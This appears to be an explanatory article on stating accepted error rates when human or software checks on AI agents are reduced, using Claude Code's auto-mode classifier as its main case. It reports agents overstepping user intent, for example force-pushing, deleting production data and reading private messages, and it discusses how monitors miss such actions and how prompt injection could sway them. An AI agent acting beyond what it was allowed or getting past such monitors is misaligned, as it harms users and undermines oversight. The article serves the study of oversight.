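# Stating the accepted error rate when oversight of AI systems is reduced

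## What an accepted error rate is and why cutting a check creates one

An accepted error rate is the numerical rate of uncaught errors that an organisation says it will tolerate after it reduces a check on an AI system. Organisations usually reduce checks to save time or money. Suppose a firm uses a language model to draft replies to its customers. At first, staff read every draft before it goes out. After some months with few problems, the firm decides that staff will read a random one in twenty and send the rest unread.

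Suppose the firm sends 10,000 replies a month and 2% of the drafts, or 200, are bad because, for example, they promise a refund the firm does not give or quote the wrong deadline. If staff read every draft and spot 90% of the bad ones, they fix 180 and 20 reach customers. Under the new rule, staff read 500 drafts, of which about 10 are bad, and spot 9. The other 191 bad drafts reach customers. By adopting the rule, the firm has accepted about 171 extra bad replies a month, even if nobody calculated the number. The increase also depends on how well the old check worked. If staff had been skimming and spotted only 30% of bad drafts, full reading would have caught 60 and the sample 3, so the change would add 57 bad replies a month.

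Manufacturers worked through this problem decades ago. *Standard Practice for Use of Process Oriented AOQL and LTPD Sampling Plans* (2023), from the American standards body ASTM, condenses the work of H. F. Dodge and H. G. Romig, who published sampling tables in the *Bell System Technical Journal* in 1941. A manufacturer that wants to replace full inspection with sampling must first choose the percentage of defective items it will tolerate. It then analyses its past inspection results to see whether the product is good enough for sampling. The firm with the customer replies neither chose a percentage of errors it would tolerate nor analysed its past results.

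One of the limits a manufacturer can choose is the "average outgoing quality limit", the highest average share of defective items that can leave inspection, whatever share came in. The limit holds because any batch that fails its sample goes back for complete inspection. The one-in-twenty rule has no such step. Staff correct the bad drafts they read and the unread ones go out, so if the model gets worse, the number of bad replies sent rises proportionally. To set a limit, the firm would have to hold each day's replies until someone had read the sample, which would use some of the time it wanted to save.

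### The basic terms

Oversight means any check, by people or software, that can stop or correct an AI system's actions or outputs. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for the EU's institutions, defines *human* oversight more narrowly in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Under its definition, at least one human operator must monitor the system, evaluate its decisions and be able to intervene. A log that nobody can act on meets neither definition. The wider definition fits current practice better because software now does much of the checking.

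The miss rate, which statisticians call the false-negative rate, is the share of harmful actions or outputs that a check lets through. The catch rate, or recall, is one minus the miss rate. The attentive staff in the example had a catch rate of 90% and a miss rate of 10%. The one-in-twenty arrangement catches 9 of every 200 bad drafts, a miss rate of 95.5%, even though the staff still catch 90% of the bad drafts they read. The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of harmless actions or outputs that a check blocks. The base rate is the share of all the system's actions or outputs that are harmful, which is 2% in the example.

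Misses and false alarms tend to trade off against each other, as they did in Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI developer Anthropic that runs commands and edits files on a user's computer. By default, it originally asked the user to approve each action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a replacement in which a classifier, a model that sorts actions into allowed and blocked, decides in the user's place. The classifier's first stage gives a quick yes-or-no verdict and leans towards blocking. Alone, it had a false-alarm rate of 8.5% on actions from ordinary staff use and missed 6.6% of a separate set of dangerous actions. A second stage reasons at more length about the actions the first stage flags. With both stages running, the false-alarm rate fell to 0.4% and the miss rate rose to 17%.

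Risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, and residual risk is what remains after all safeguards are applied. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) gives an example from AI training in which a model schemes, meaning it covertly pursues its own aims. OpenAI and the research group Apollo Research reported a technique that cut the rate of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. The scheming that remains may fall under the residual risk that the developer accepts.

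Risk acceptance is a decision, by someone with the authority to make it, to proceed despite a known residual risk. Feakins and colleagues assign the decision to a "risk owner", who either accepts the risk or puts more resources into reducing it. By that standard, the firm accepted the residual risk of 191 bad replies a month in effect but not formally, because nobody with authority knew the figure.

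A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, and AI developers have recently become interested in using it for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power. If someone removes a check, the argument that the system is still acceptably safe needs to include an error rate.

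### Three numbers that people confuse

People use "error rate" for the miss rate measured in a test, the number of errors expected in use, and the limit an organisation says it will tolerate. These three figures can differ widely.

A measured miss rate depends on both the check and the cases used to test it, so the same classifier can have several correct miss rates. Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in real staff sessions, and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to smuggle data out. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in later testing the classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands in a study with paid testers, and 7% of a set of synthetic attacks built with Apollo Research. Anthropic warns that the 7% "should not be taken as the miss rate on real traffic". The 17% figure is the most relevant to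 everyday use because it comes from real sessions, but it is also the least precise. With only 52 cases, a standard 95% interval runs from about 9% to 30%.

Estimating the number of errors in use also requires the base rate of dangerous actions and the total volume of actions. A check with a 17% miss rate lets through 17% of the dangerous actions, not 17% of all actions. If one action in a thousand were dangerous, it would let through 17 dangerous actions in every 100,000; if one in a hundred were, it would let through 170. Anthropic's account of how it built auto mode gives the miss rate but not the base rate, so a customer cannot use it to work out how many dangerous actions to expect. Even with both figures, the estimate could be wrong, because risks measured in a laboratory may differ from those that emerge in real settings, as *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the AI guidance from the US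 standards agency NIST, cautions.

The firm has to choose its own limit. It might decide to tolerate at most 50 bad replies a month, but no test could have produced that figure, because it depends on what a bad reply costs and what the firm gains by reading less. NIST defines "risk tolerance" as an organisation's readiness to bear risk in order to achieve its objectives, and declines to prescribe a level. In its first account of auto mode, Anthropic writes that whether 17% is acceptable depends on what the feature is compared with. Auto mode is a substantial improvement for users who had switched off all prompts, and arguably a step back for those who approve each action with care. This answer is fair and unusually candid, but Anthropic doesn't give a miss rate at which it would withdraw the feature.

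The three numbers can also change independently. If the firm's supplier updates the model and the share of bad drafts doubles to 4%, the bad replies reaching customers rise from 191 a month to 382, while the readers' measured miss rate stays at 10% and the limit stays at 50. Had the firm written down that limit beforehand, it would have rejected the one-in-twenty plan. If it had instead set the limit at its own forecast of 191, the limit would only have described the plan it already had.

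### How organisations cut a check

An organisation can replace a check with software, apply it only to a sample, narrow its scope, shorten it or remove it. In each case, both the number and the kind of uncaught errors matter.

Software that replaces a human reader lets through whatever it systematically misjudges. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. In one case, a user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes), and the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of a piece of code. A tired human might approve one such command and stop the next, but a classifier that makes this mistake is likely to repeat it for every user who phrases a request that way.

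Sampling lets through a representative mix of errors, in proportion to the share of items that nobody reads. If the items are chosen at random, this makes sampling the cut whose effect is easiest to quantify. Sampling is weak against rare, ruinous errors. If reviewers read one item in twenty, a single reply that could ruin the firm has a 95% chance of going out unread.

Narrowing a check's scope means that some categories skip it, and within those categories the miss rate is 100%. In auto mode, file searches and edits inside the user's project folder never reach the classifier. Anthropic reasons that searches cannot change anything and that users can review edits afterwards through version control, which keeps earlier copies. That is sensible, but it relies on users actually reviewing the edits. The customer-service firm might likewise stop reading replies about opening hours, and would then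 miss any that also promise a refund.

A shortened check gives each item less time or less information, so errors that take effort to see get through. Staff who read a draft without opening the customer's account will still notice rudeness, but not a wrong balance. Anthropic deliberately withholds the output of the agent's tools from its classifier, because hostile text in that output could sway it. As a result, when the agent tries to cancel "job abc123", which the user never mentioned, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked the name up or invented it.

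Removing a check lets through everything it used to catch. Claude Code has a setting that removes a check, and by Anthropic's count a quarter of interactive sessions started in it in mid-2026. About half of the active users of the command-line version had also written their own rules exempting some shell commands from approval. So individual users who wanted fewer interruptions made many of these cuts, and probably few of them estimated an error rate first.

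*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists error correction as only one of the roles that a human may play in an automated decision. A human may also justify the decision or be accountable for it. An accepted error rate accounts only for error correction, so a firm that relies on its reviewers for the other roles has to weigh those separately when it cuts a check.

### Why state the number, and why organisations do not

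Once the number is written down, a colleague who thinks 50 bad replies a month is too many can dispute that figure, and a named person can take responsibility for it. Six months later, someone can count the bad replies and check whether the total stayed within the limit.

The literature on safety cases supports this mostly by argument. Feakins and colleagues argue that a documented process gives developers evidence that they considered the risks systematically, and lets outsiders see which steps they took and when. NIST expects documenting residual risks to make a provider consider them fully and to inform the system's users.

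In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) want decision-makers to write down what they understand about a system, what they do not, and whether the gap matters, in a form that others can challenge and revise. They worry partly that AI tools can now produce safety documents that look coherent although no human understands them. A stated error rate could have the same problem if the person signing cannot explain where it came from. They tried their method on a fictional robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent, and found that it changed the system's design as well as the paperwork. They also devised tests of a decision-maker's understanding but have not yet run them on anyone.

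Organisations have reasons to leave out the accepted error rate, some better than others. Publishing a miss rate with a description of what gets past the check shows attackers what to try. A written tolerance for errors could look terrible in court if one of those errors hurts someone, and Crootof and colleagues point out that liability rules already influence whether organisations keep a human in the process. Dangerous actions may be so rare that an estimate rests on a few dozen cases, as Anthropic's did, because Claude has to attempt something dangerous in a real session before anyone can capture and label it. Often nobody measured the old check, so there is no baseline to compare the new one with. NIST considers this gap hard to fill because AI systems perform tasks differently from people. The gap may also hide an unwelcome result, given that the paid testers in Anthropic's study stopped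 only 13.6% of the dangerous commands they saw.

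## Measuring what the old check caught and what the new one misses

The customer-service firm cannot work out how many more bad replies its one-in-twenty rule lets through until it knows what full reading used to catch. In the earlier example, the rule added 171 bad replies a month if staff had been reading attentively and 57 if they had been skimming. A manager cannot tell from the approved drafts alone which they were doing. The firm therefore needs to measure the old check first, on the same harmful cases it uses to test the new one.

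Suppose the firm wants to replace its readers with a software filter. The supplier reports a 92% catch rate, compared with 90% for the readers. The filter could still be the worse check, because the supplier may have tested it on easier drafts. To find out, the firm can give the readers and the filter the same 200 bad drafts and record which ones each catches. The drafts that only the readers catch matter most, because those are the errors the firm will start letting through. Even if the readers and the filter each catch 180, the 20 that the filter misses might all promise refunds the firm does not give, and the readers might have caught all 20. The test also needs harmless drafts to show how often each check blocks them by mistake, because a filter that blocked every draft would have a perfect catch rate.

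The fullest public example of such a measurement comes from Anthropic's replacement of the approval prompts in Claude Code with auto mode. Anthropic measured only the classifier in March 2026, then measured people as well in August.

### The March figures

Anthropic published its first figures for auto mode on 25 March 2026, when users still had to switch the feature on. Auto mode needlessly blocked about 40 of 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions (0.4%). It missed about nine of 52 real "overeager" actions (17%), in which the agent understood the user's goal but did more than the user would have approved. It also missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

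Anthropic took the 52 overeager actions from sessions that were flagged afterwards or in which an employee had refused the action. This sample cannot show how often humans catch such actions, because some were included precisely because employees caught them, and any dangerous action that everybody overlooked was left out. The selection may also make the classifier look better than it is, if the actions people notice tend to be the blatant ones.

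Anthropic had only an approval rate for the old check. Users accepted 93% of permission prompts in March and 97% by August. This rate doesn't measure what share of dangerous requests users approved. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, a reviewer who refuses only the dangerous ones approves 99.9% of requests, and a reviewer who never reads anything approves 100%. Someone who refuses 3% could be stopping every dangerous request or none of them. Anthropic's August figure for plans is more informative, with users rejecting 39% of those Claude presents for approval. People evidently do push back on some dialogues, although a plan for a whole task gives them more to disagree with than a single command does.

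Without a human baseline, Anthropic could only say that how auto mode compares with manual review depends on the user, and that it is "arguably a regression" for anyone who reviews every action carefully. It warned against replacing such review with auto mode on high-stakes infrastructure. The launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, compared the feature's risk only with that of skipping all permissions. That comparison doesn't require a study of human reviewers, because a user who has switched off the prompts has a catch rate of zero.

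OpenAI made a similar change to its own coding agent, Codex, a month later. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a second agent that decides whether Codex may act outside its sandbox, the walled-off area where it can work freely. The reviewing agent denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved. OpenAI thus treated users' approvals as evidence that a request was harmless, and it does not report how often people catch dangerous ones. Yet OpenAI also gives as a reason for the change that users approve commands without fully understanding them, so some of the requests counted as harmless may be ones that users should have refused.

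### The August study

On 7 August 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The change took effect a week later, as Hall reported in *PSA* (2026) for the news site 9to5Mac. People who had never chosen a mode and had been approving actions by hand would get the classifier unless they switched back. Comparing the classifier with no check could not justify replacing manual approval, so Anthropic needed to know how well people reviewed actions themselves.

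Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew that they were being evaluated but not which behaviour was under test. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands the testers approved, and that the testers refused 6 the classifier missed. By subtraction, both checks caught 137 commands and neither caught the remaining 110.

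| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The classifier allowed six commands that a tester had refused, or 0.6% of the total, but it stopped 800 that testers had approved, or 76%. Having reviewers like these also check everything the classifier allowed would have added little, raising the combined catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

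The same breakdown is useful when a developer updates a classifier. After Anthropic strengthened auto mode against attacks devised by Apollo Research, Apollo tested it again on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. The overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, but those figures alone would not show that the update had introduced new misses.

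### Approval fatigue

The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in their sessions and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's catch rate stayed level. This is approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve after many prompts. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity called it a core vulnerability in their responses to a government consultation.

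Users describe the same thing. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed software practitioners who use AI agents. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, a fifth said they approve by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. Salerno and colleagues think the last figure is probably too low because it is self-reported.

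Fatigue cannot fully explain the 13.6%, though, because testers who had seen few prompts still let through about 83% of the dangerous commands. The prompts may also be hard to judge, even for someone who reads them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents harming users' files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had let actions through without a prompt, often to avoid answering hundreds in a session. In 31 the user had seen a prompt that gave the command but not its effect. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but a user who approves it also approves everything in the script.

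### Whether the testers resemble real users

The testers were also working in an environment built for the study, where a mistake could not destroy their own code. Among the practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues surveyed, 82.2% said they were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. A tester who approves a deletion in a throwaway environment may be judging the stakes correctly. The same people would therefore probably catch more than 13.6% on their own machines, but nobody has measured how much more.

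Every tester in the study saw the dangerous command, but many real users would not have. By Anthropic's count, 62% of users have at some point switched off the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A fair baseline for the old check as people actually used it would count dangerous commands that ran without a prompt as misses, because nobody could refuse them. This would lower the human catch rate.

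It is also unclear how skilled the testers were. Anthropic calls them "paid professional testers" in its text but "paid developers" in a chart caption, which the software developer Willison (2026) quotes on his blog. Anthropic does not say how many different commands the vendor planted. If there were only a few, the classifier was judging near-copies of the same case many times, and we would learn less about it from the 1,053 trials than from the same number of distinct cases.

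Each tester faced only one dangerous command, so the study cannot show whether every tester would catch about one such command in seven, or whether one tester in seven would catch nearly all of them and the others none. In the second case, a company could find its careful reviewers and give them the risky work, and the classifier might catch fewer dangerous commands than those reviewers would. Planting several commands per tester would have shown which possibility is closer to the truth, but it might have alerted the testers to what the study was about.

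The August announcement also gives no false-alarm rate for the testers or the classifier. The classifier may have blocked many more harmless commands than the testers refused, or far fewer. The 0.4% from March does not settle this, because Anthropic has since changed the classifier. One customer found a block in about 10% of its sessions, but a session can contain hundreds of actions, and some of those blocks were presumably correct.

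### A human baseline from a different test

An independent experiment from the same month found a much higher human catch rate. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recruited American adults from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The agent attempted 18 actions. The assigned tasks required 11 of them, and the other seven were overreach, such as reading the user's private messages. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach, more than four times the rate of Anthropic's testers, and allowed 94.1% of the required actions.

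Several features of Yan's test could explain the gap. Participants made only 18 decisions, which left little time for fatigue. More than a third of the actions they saw were overreach, whereas Anthropic's vendor planted a single command in each session. Yan's participants also read plain descriptions of each action that stated the amount of money or the recipient. The agent was acting for an imaginary user in both studies, so a lack of personal stake cannot explain the difference by itself.

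The choice of cases also mattered. In Yan's experiment, 88% of the participants who reviewed every action let the agent make an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it announce the user's trip in a public post. Excluding the airport call, the same participants blocked 68% of the overreach. Many who allowed the call may have welcomed it. Yan counted any action the task did not require as overreach, even if the participant would have liked it. A more permissive definition would have produced a better human baseline from the same decisions.

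Yan tested two alternatives to the old check on the same simulated day. In one, with 44 other participants, a model let eight of the required actions run and referred the remaining ten actions to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. The participants approved 46% of the overreach referred to them. Testing only the model would have given a catch rate of 100%, but the whole arrangement stopped 54%. Claude Code's auto mode usually avoids this problem by blocking the action and leaving the agent to find another way, but it falls back on manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

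The last 35 participants wrote standing rules beforehand, such as "never" or "ask" for anything that spends money. They blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than those who approved each action, mainly because they chose "ask" for most rules and then said yes. They felt no less in control than the other participants, so a user satisfaction survey would not have revealed the difference.

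Confidence is an equally poor guide in programming. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people coding tasks with an agent whose code was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly failed, and sometimes had a hidden defect that passed the available checks. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects and remained highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others found evidence of the defect but misread it. A firm that tests its reviewers on obvious mistakes would therefore overestimate how many subtle ones they catch.

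On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps the following week, and noted that the August data came from Claude Code alone. Many people who use the other apps are not programmers, and the actions they approve may resemble those in Yan's simulated day more than shell commands. The 13.6% human baseline, which comes from a coding study, may be far too low for them. Anthropic has published no separate baseline for these users.

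### The comparison from real use

Anthropic's August post also compares real sessions, where users, unlike testers, had something at stake. The comparison covers Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety pipeline had flagged for review, and only from accounts whose owners had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for it. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. "Serious" meant at least as bad as deleting rows from a live service's production database. Auto mode also had the lower rate at every other level of severity.

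These percentages describe only flagged sessions, and Anthropic does not say what share of each mode's sessions the pipeline flagged. Suppose it flagged 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, perhaps because a block by the classifier tends to trigger a flag even when no harm follows. Then about six of every 10,000 manual sessions would be harmful, compared with about seven in auto mode, making auto mode slightly worse. The true shares could just as easily make auto mode look better than the published figures do. Dividing the harmful sessions by all sessions in each mode would remove this particular doubt.

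Users also chose their mode, and some choose manual approval for the riskiest work, as Anthropic recommends for high-stakes changes to production systems. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), Anthropic's collection of customer accounts, describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who uses auto mode for most things but checks each action by hand when a session touches production infrastructure. If many users do this, manual sessions offer more chances to cause serious harm and could have a worse record even if manual approval is the better check. Comparing sessions within the same kind of task would help. Randomly assigning users to a mode would be better still, though a company might hesitate to assign people to the check it believes is weaker.

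The post also reports a test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Trajectory Labs, an outside firm that Anthropic commissioned, ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded against three Claude models running in auto mode. But even with all permission checks switched off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. The models themselves resisted nearly every attack, so we can learn little from the perfect score about what auto mode added. The effect of OpenAI's automated reviewer was large enough to measure. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with the reviewer.

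### Choices for whoever measures the baseline

Someone measuring an old check has to choose between real and planted cases. Real cases resemble the errors the check will face, but the measurer can use only those that somebody found. Planted cases have known answers, so the measurer can count every miss, but they may be too easy or too strange. The classifier missed 17% of real overeager actions and 11% of the dangerous commands that a vendor planted in unrelated sessions. The real actions may have been harder to catch partly because an overeager agent is usually trying to solve the user's problem, so its action can look like a reasonable next step. With only 52 real actions, chance could also explain the difference. In outside tests, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring the Permission Gate* a far higher miss rate for auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks. They regard these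 tasks as a different workload and don't think the result contradicts Anthropic's figures.

The customer-service firm could combine the two approaches by planting real bad drafts from its own files. It should include both drafts that staff caught, which appear in their corrections, and drafts they missed, which appear in customer complaints. A second reader would find some of both by checking a random sample of all drafts without seeing the first reader's decisions.

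The measurer must also decide whose performance counts as the old check. Anthropic asked whether auto mode was at least as safe as the average user who clicks through the prompts. That comparison makes sense for a company choosing one default for a very large number of users, but not for a team whose engineers read every command before it reaches a production system. Anthropic's March warning about careful reviewers still applies to such a team. If its reviewers catch 95% of dangerous commands, switching to a classifier that catches 89% would raise the number missed from 5 in every 100 to 11. The 95% is only an illustration, because no published study has measured careful reviewers on commands like these. A team can measure its own rate by planting test commands among its engineers' prompts, as the vendor did.

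Anthropic ran or commissioned every test in its August post, and it benefits when users accept the change, since Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default, according to Vorwerck. The results shouldn't be dismissed for that reason. Anthropic published the unflattering 17% in March, and outsiders had already documented approval fatigue. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is also so wide that people would have to do several times better in real work to close it. But Anthropic decided what counted as dangerous, which reviewers to hire and which comparisons to publish, and each of those decisions can change a baseline substantially, as Yan's results show. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompting but still wants more independent confirmation, particularly on prompt injection. An outside group could repeat the planted-command study without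 access to Anthropic's models or private data, but repeating the comparison of real sessions would need Anthropic's cooperation.

Anthropic's posts on auto mode give measured error rates but no accepted limit. The closest thing to a limit is the August comparison with an average user, but it would be a very loose one. The average tester missed 86% of the planted commands, so a classifier that missed 85% would pass. Anthropic presumably would not make such a classifier the default, which suggests that it has a stricter, unpublished limit in mind.

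## Turning a miss rate into a number of accepted errors

A miss rate becomes a number of errors once an organisation knows how much its system does and how often the system does something harmful:

expected uncaught errors = number of actions × base rate × miss rate

Running the same calculation for the old check and subtracting the result gives the change that the cut causes.

If a company's AI agents perform a million actions a day and one in 10,000 is dangerous, they perform 100 dangerous actions a day. If staff approve actions by hand and catch 13.6% of the dangerous ones, as Anthropic's paid testers did, about 86 get through. A classifier that catches 89% lets 11 through, so replacing staff approval with the classifier would prevent about 75 uncaught dangerous actions a day. But if staff catch 95%, only 5 get through, and the classifier would add 6 a day, or about 2,200 a year.

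The number of actions has to include those that never reach the check. Suppose 20 of the 100 dangerous actions skip the classifier. The classifier lets through about 9 of the other 80, so the daily total of missed actions is 29 instead of 11.

To estimate its base rate, the company would have to sort the blocked actions, count the dangerous ones and divide by the catch rate. The total number of blocks is not enough, because most blocks would be false alarms. With the March figures for auto mode, a 17% miss rate and a 0.4% false-alarm rate, the classifier would block 83 dangerous actions a day and about 4,000 harmless ones, which gives an estimate of 100 dangerous actions a day (83 ÷ 0.83). This estimate assumes that the catch rate from the test holds in real use.

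### When the inputs are wrong

The base rate is usually the least certain of the three inputs, and an error in it changes the answer by the same factor. The table shows the hypothetical company's uncaught errors per day if the true base rate is ten times lower or higher than it estimates.

| Check | Miss rate | 1 in 100,000 dangerous | 1 in 10,000 dangerous | 1 in 1,000 dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
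| Manual approval, at the paid testers' rate | 86.4% | 8.6 | 86 | 864 |
| Classifier, at its rate on real overeager actions | 17% | 1.7 | 17 | 170 |
| Classifier, at its rate on planted commands | 11% | 1.1 | 11 | 110 |

A wrong base rate doesn't change which check is better, because it changes every row by the same factor, but it can push the total past a promised limit. If the company has said it will tolerate 20 uncaught errors a day, the classifier meets that limit in the middle column but lets through at least five times as many in the last. An organisation that has never measured its base rate therefore has no grounds for promising a daily limit, although it can still say which check is better.

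Volume matters too, because organisations often remove a check in order to work faster. If the agents' output doubles to two million actions a day, the classifier that missed 11 errors will miss 22. That is still far fewer than 86, and volume would have to grow almost eightfold to bring the misses back to that level. A company that replaced careful reviewers would go from 5 uncaught errors to 22. Anthropic reports that, among its team and enterprise customers, users of auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests. If actions grew in proportion, 11 misses would become about 14. Actions may have grown more than that, since pull requests count only finished work, but the people who adopted auto mode may have been more productive to begin with.

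### Small samples and clean records

The 17% miss rate comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, so its 95% interval is wide, at roughly 9% to 30%. (If someone repeated the test many times on fresh samples and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.) For the hypothetical company, that means 9 to 30 uncaught errors a day. The 1,053 planted commands give a narrower interval, about 9% to 13%, provided the commands were really different from one another. Anthropic would need a sample of about 220 real dangerous actions to estimate the 17% rate to within five percentage points either way, and about 1,350 to estimate it to within two.

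An interval like this covers only random sampling error. It does not cover any bias in how Anthropic selected the 52 actions, and collecting more cases in the same way would not remove it.

A test in which the check misses nothing needs a different calculation, because the true miss rate may still be above zero. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of catching *n* dangerous actions in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper bound on the miss rate of roughly 3/*n*, which is known as the "rule of three". Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to fellow surgeons who were reporting no deaths or complications from keyhole operations. The approximation works for samples larger than about 30.

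By this rule, supporting a claim of fewer than one failure in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. One failure raises the requirement to about 47,000. If the claim is that the check misses fewer than one in 10,000 *dangerous* actions, each trial has to be a dangerous action, and the hypothetical company would need 300 days to produce 30,000 of them.

The trials also have to be independent. Treating all 720 failed attacks in Anthropic's prompt-injection test as independent trials gives an upper bound of about 0.4%. But if an attack that fails once in a scenario nearly always fails there again, running each of the 72 scenarios ten times adds little evidence, and the bound is closer to 3/72, or about 4%.

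Drug companies use the rule for side effects discovered only after a drug is on sale. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance is to divide three by the number of patients in the trials rather than estimate a frequency from the reports that doctors and patients happen to send in. An AI developer who estimates misses from user complaints has the same problem, since many people who suffer an error never notice or report it.

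The bound is deliberately pessimistic, which can cause trouble when it is used in further calculations. Suppose a new check missed none of 60 dangerous actions and the old one missed 40 of 1,000. The rule of three gives the new check an upper bound of 5%, which looks worse than the old check's 4%, although the evidence so far favours the new one. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises this kind of mixing and adds that combining several such bounds compounds their pessimism beyond the stated 5%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends being "candid" rather than "conservative", by carrying the whole range of plausible rates through to the decision. For an organisation stating an accepted error rate, that means giving both a best estimate and an upper bound, and labelling each.

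### Weighting errors by severity

Eleven overwritten scratch files do less harm than one leaked customer database, which could ruin a company. In its comparison of real sessions, Anthropic counted a harm as serious if it scored at least 7 on a scale from 0, for a fully reversible action in the user's own workspace, to 10, for irreversible harm to a whole company. A scale like this can rank errors but should not go into the formula, because its scores are not proportional to harm. A 10 is more than 43% worse than a 7. The formula needs costs, or at least separate counts for each level of harm.

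Suppose that of the hypothetical company's 100 dangerous actions a day, 90 would cost $100 each to fix, nine would cost $10,000 each and one would cost $1 million. A check that misses 11% of each kind lets through about 11 errors a day, at an expected cost of about $121,000. A second check misses 17% of the first two kinds but only 2% of the $1 million kind. It would rank worse on overall miss rate because it lets through about 17 errors a day, but their expected cost is only about $37,000.

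Ruinous errors account for most of the average daily loss, but they also have the fewest test cases. To support the 2% figure, the company would need to test the check on about 150 ruinous attempts without a single miss. The average also hides the size of individual losses. Even the better check would let a million-dollar error through about once every 50 days, so a low daily average should be little reassurance to a company that could not survive one such loss.

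### Combining two checks

When either of two checks can stop an action, their miss rates can be multiplied only if the checks fail independently, meaning that a miss by one makes a miss by the other no more likely. If reviewers miss 5% of dangerous actions and a classifier misses 11%, independent checks would together miss 0.55%, or about one uncaught error every two days for the hypothetical company. If the classifier misses every action that the reviewers miss, 5 errors get through each day, about nine times as many.

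In Anthropic's study with paid testers, the testers refused 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5.2% of those it allowed (6 of 116). If the two checks had failed independently, about 100 commands would have got past both, and 110 did. The difference is small because the testers caught so little anyway. The gap between 14.6% and 5.2% is more worrying because it suggests that the commands the classifier missed, for which a second check would have been most useful, were also harder for people to spot.

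Software engineers found the same pattern when they tried to make programs safer by having separate teams write several versions and letting the versions vote. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, show how much the estimated failure rate depends on assuming that the versions fail independently. If three versions run once a second and each fails once in a million runs, the chance of the system failing in an hour is about one in 100 million under that assumption. Without it, the chance could be anything from zero to about one in 100. In the best-known experiment on independence, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict.

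Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why versions of a program written by separate teams may not fail independently. Some inputs are harder than others. If one version fails on an input, the input is probably hard, so the other versions are more likely to fail on it too. A command that runs an innocent-looking script with something dangerous inside is hard for a person to judge, and may be hard for a classifier as well.

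The remedy is to run both checks on the same cases and count the errors that both miss. With miss rates of several per cent, a few hundred or a few thousand cases are enough. By contrast, the aircraft software that Butler and Finelli discussed failed too rarely for anyone to wait for shared failures to appear.

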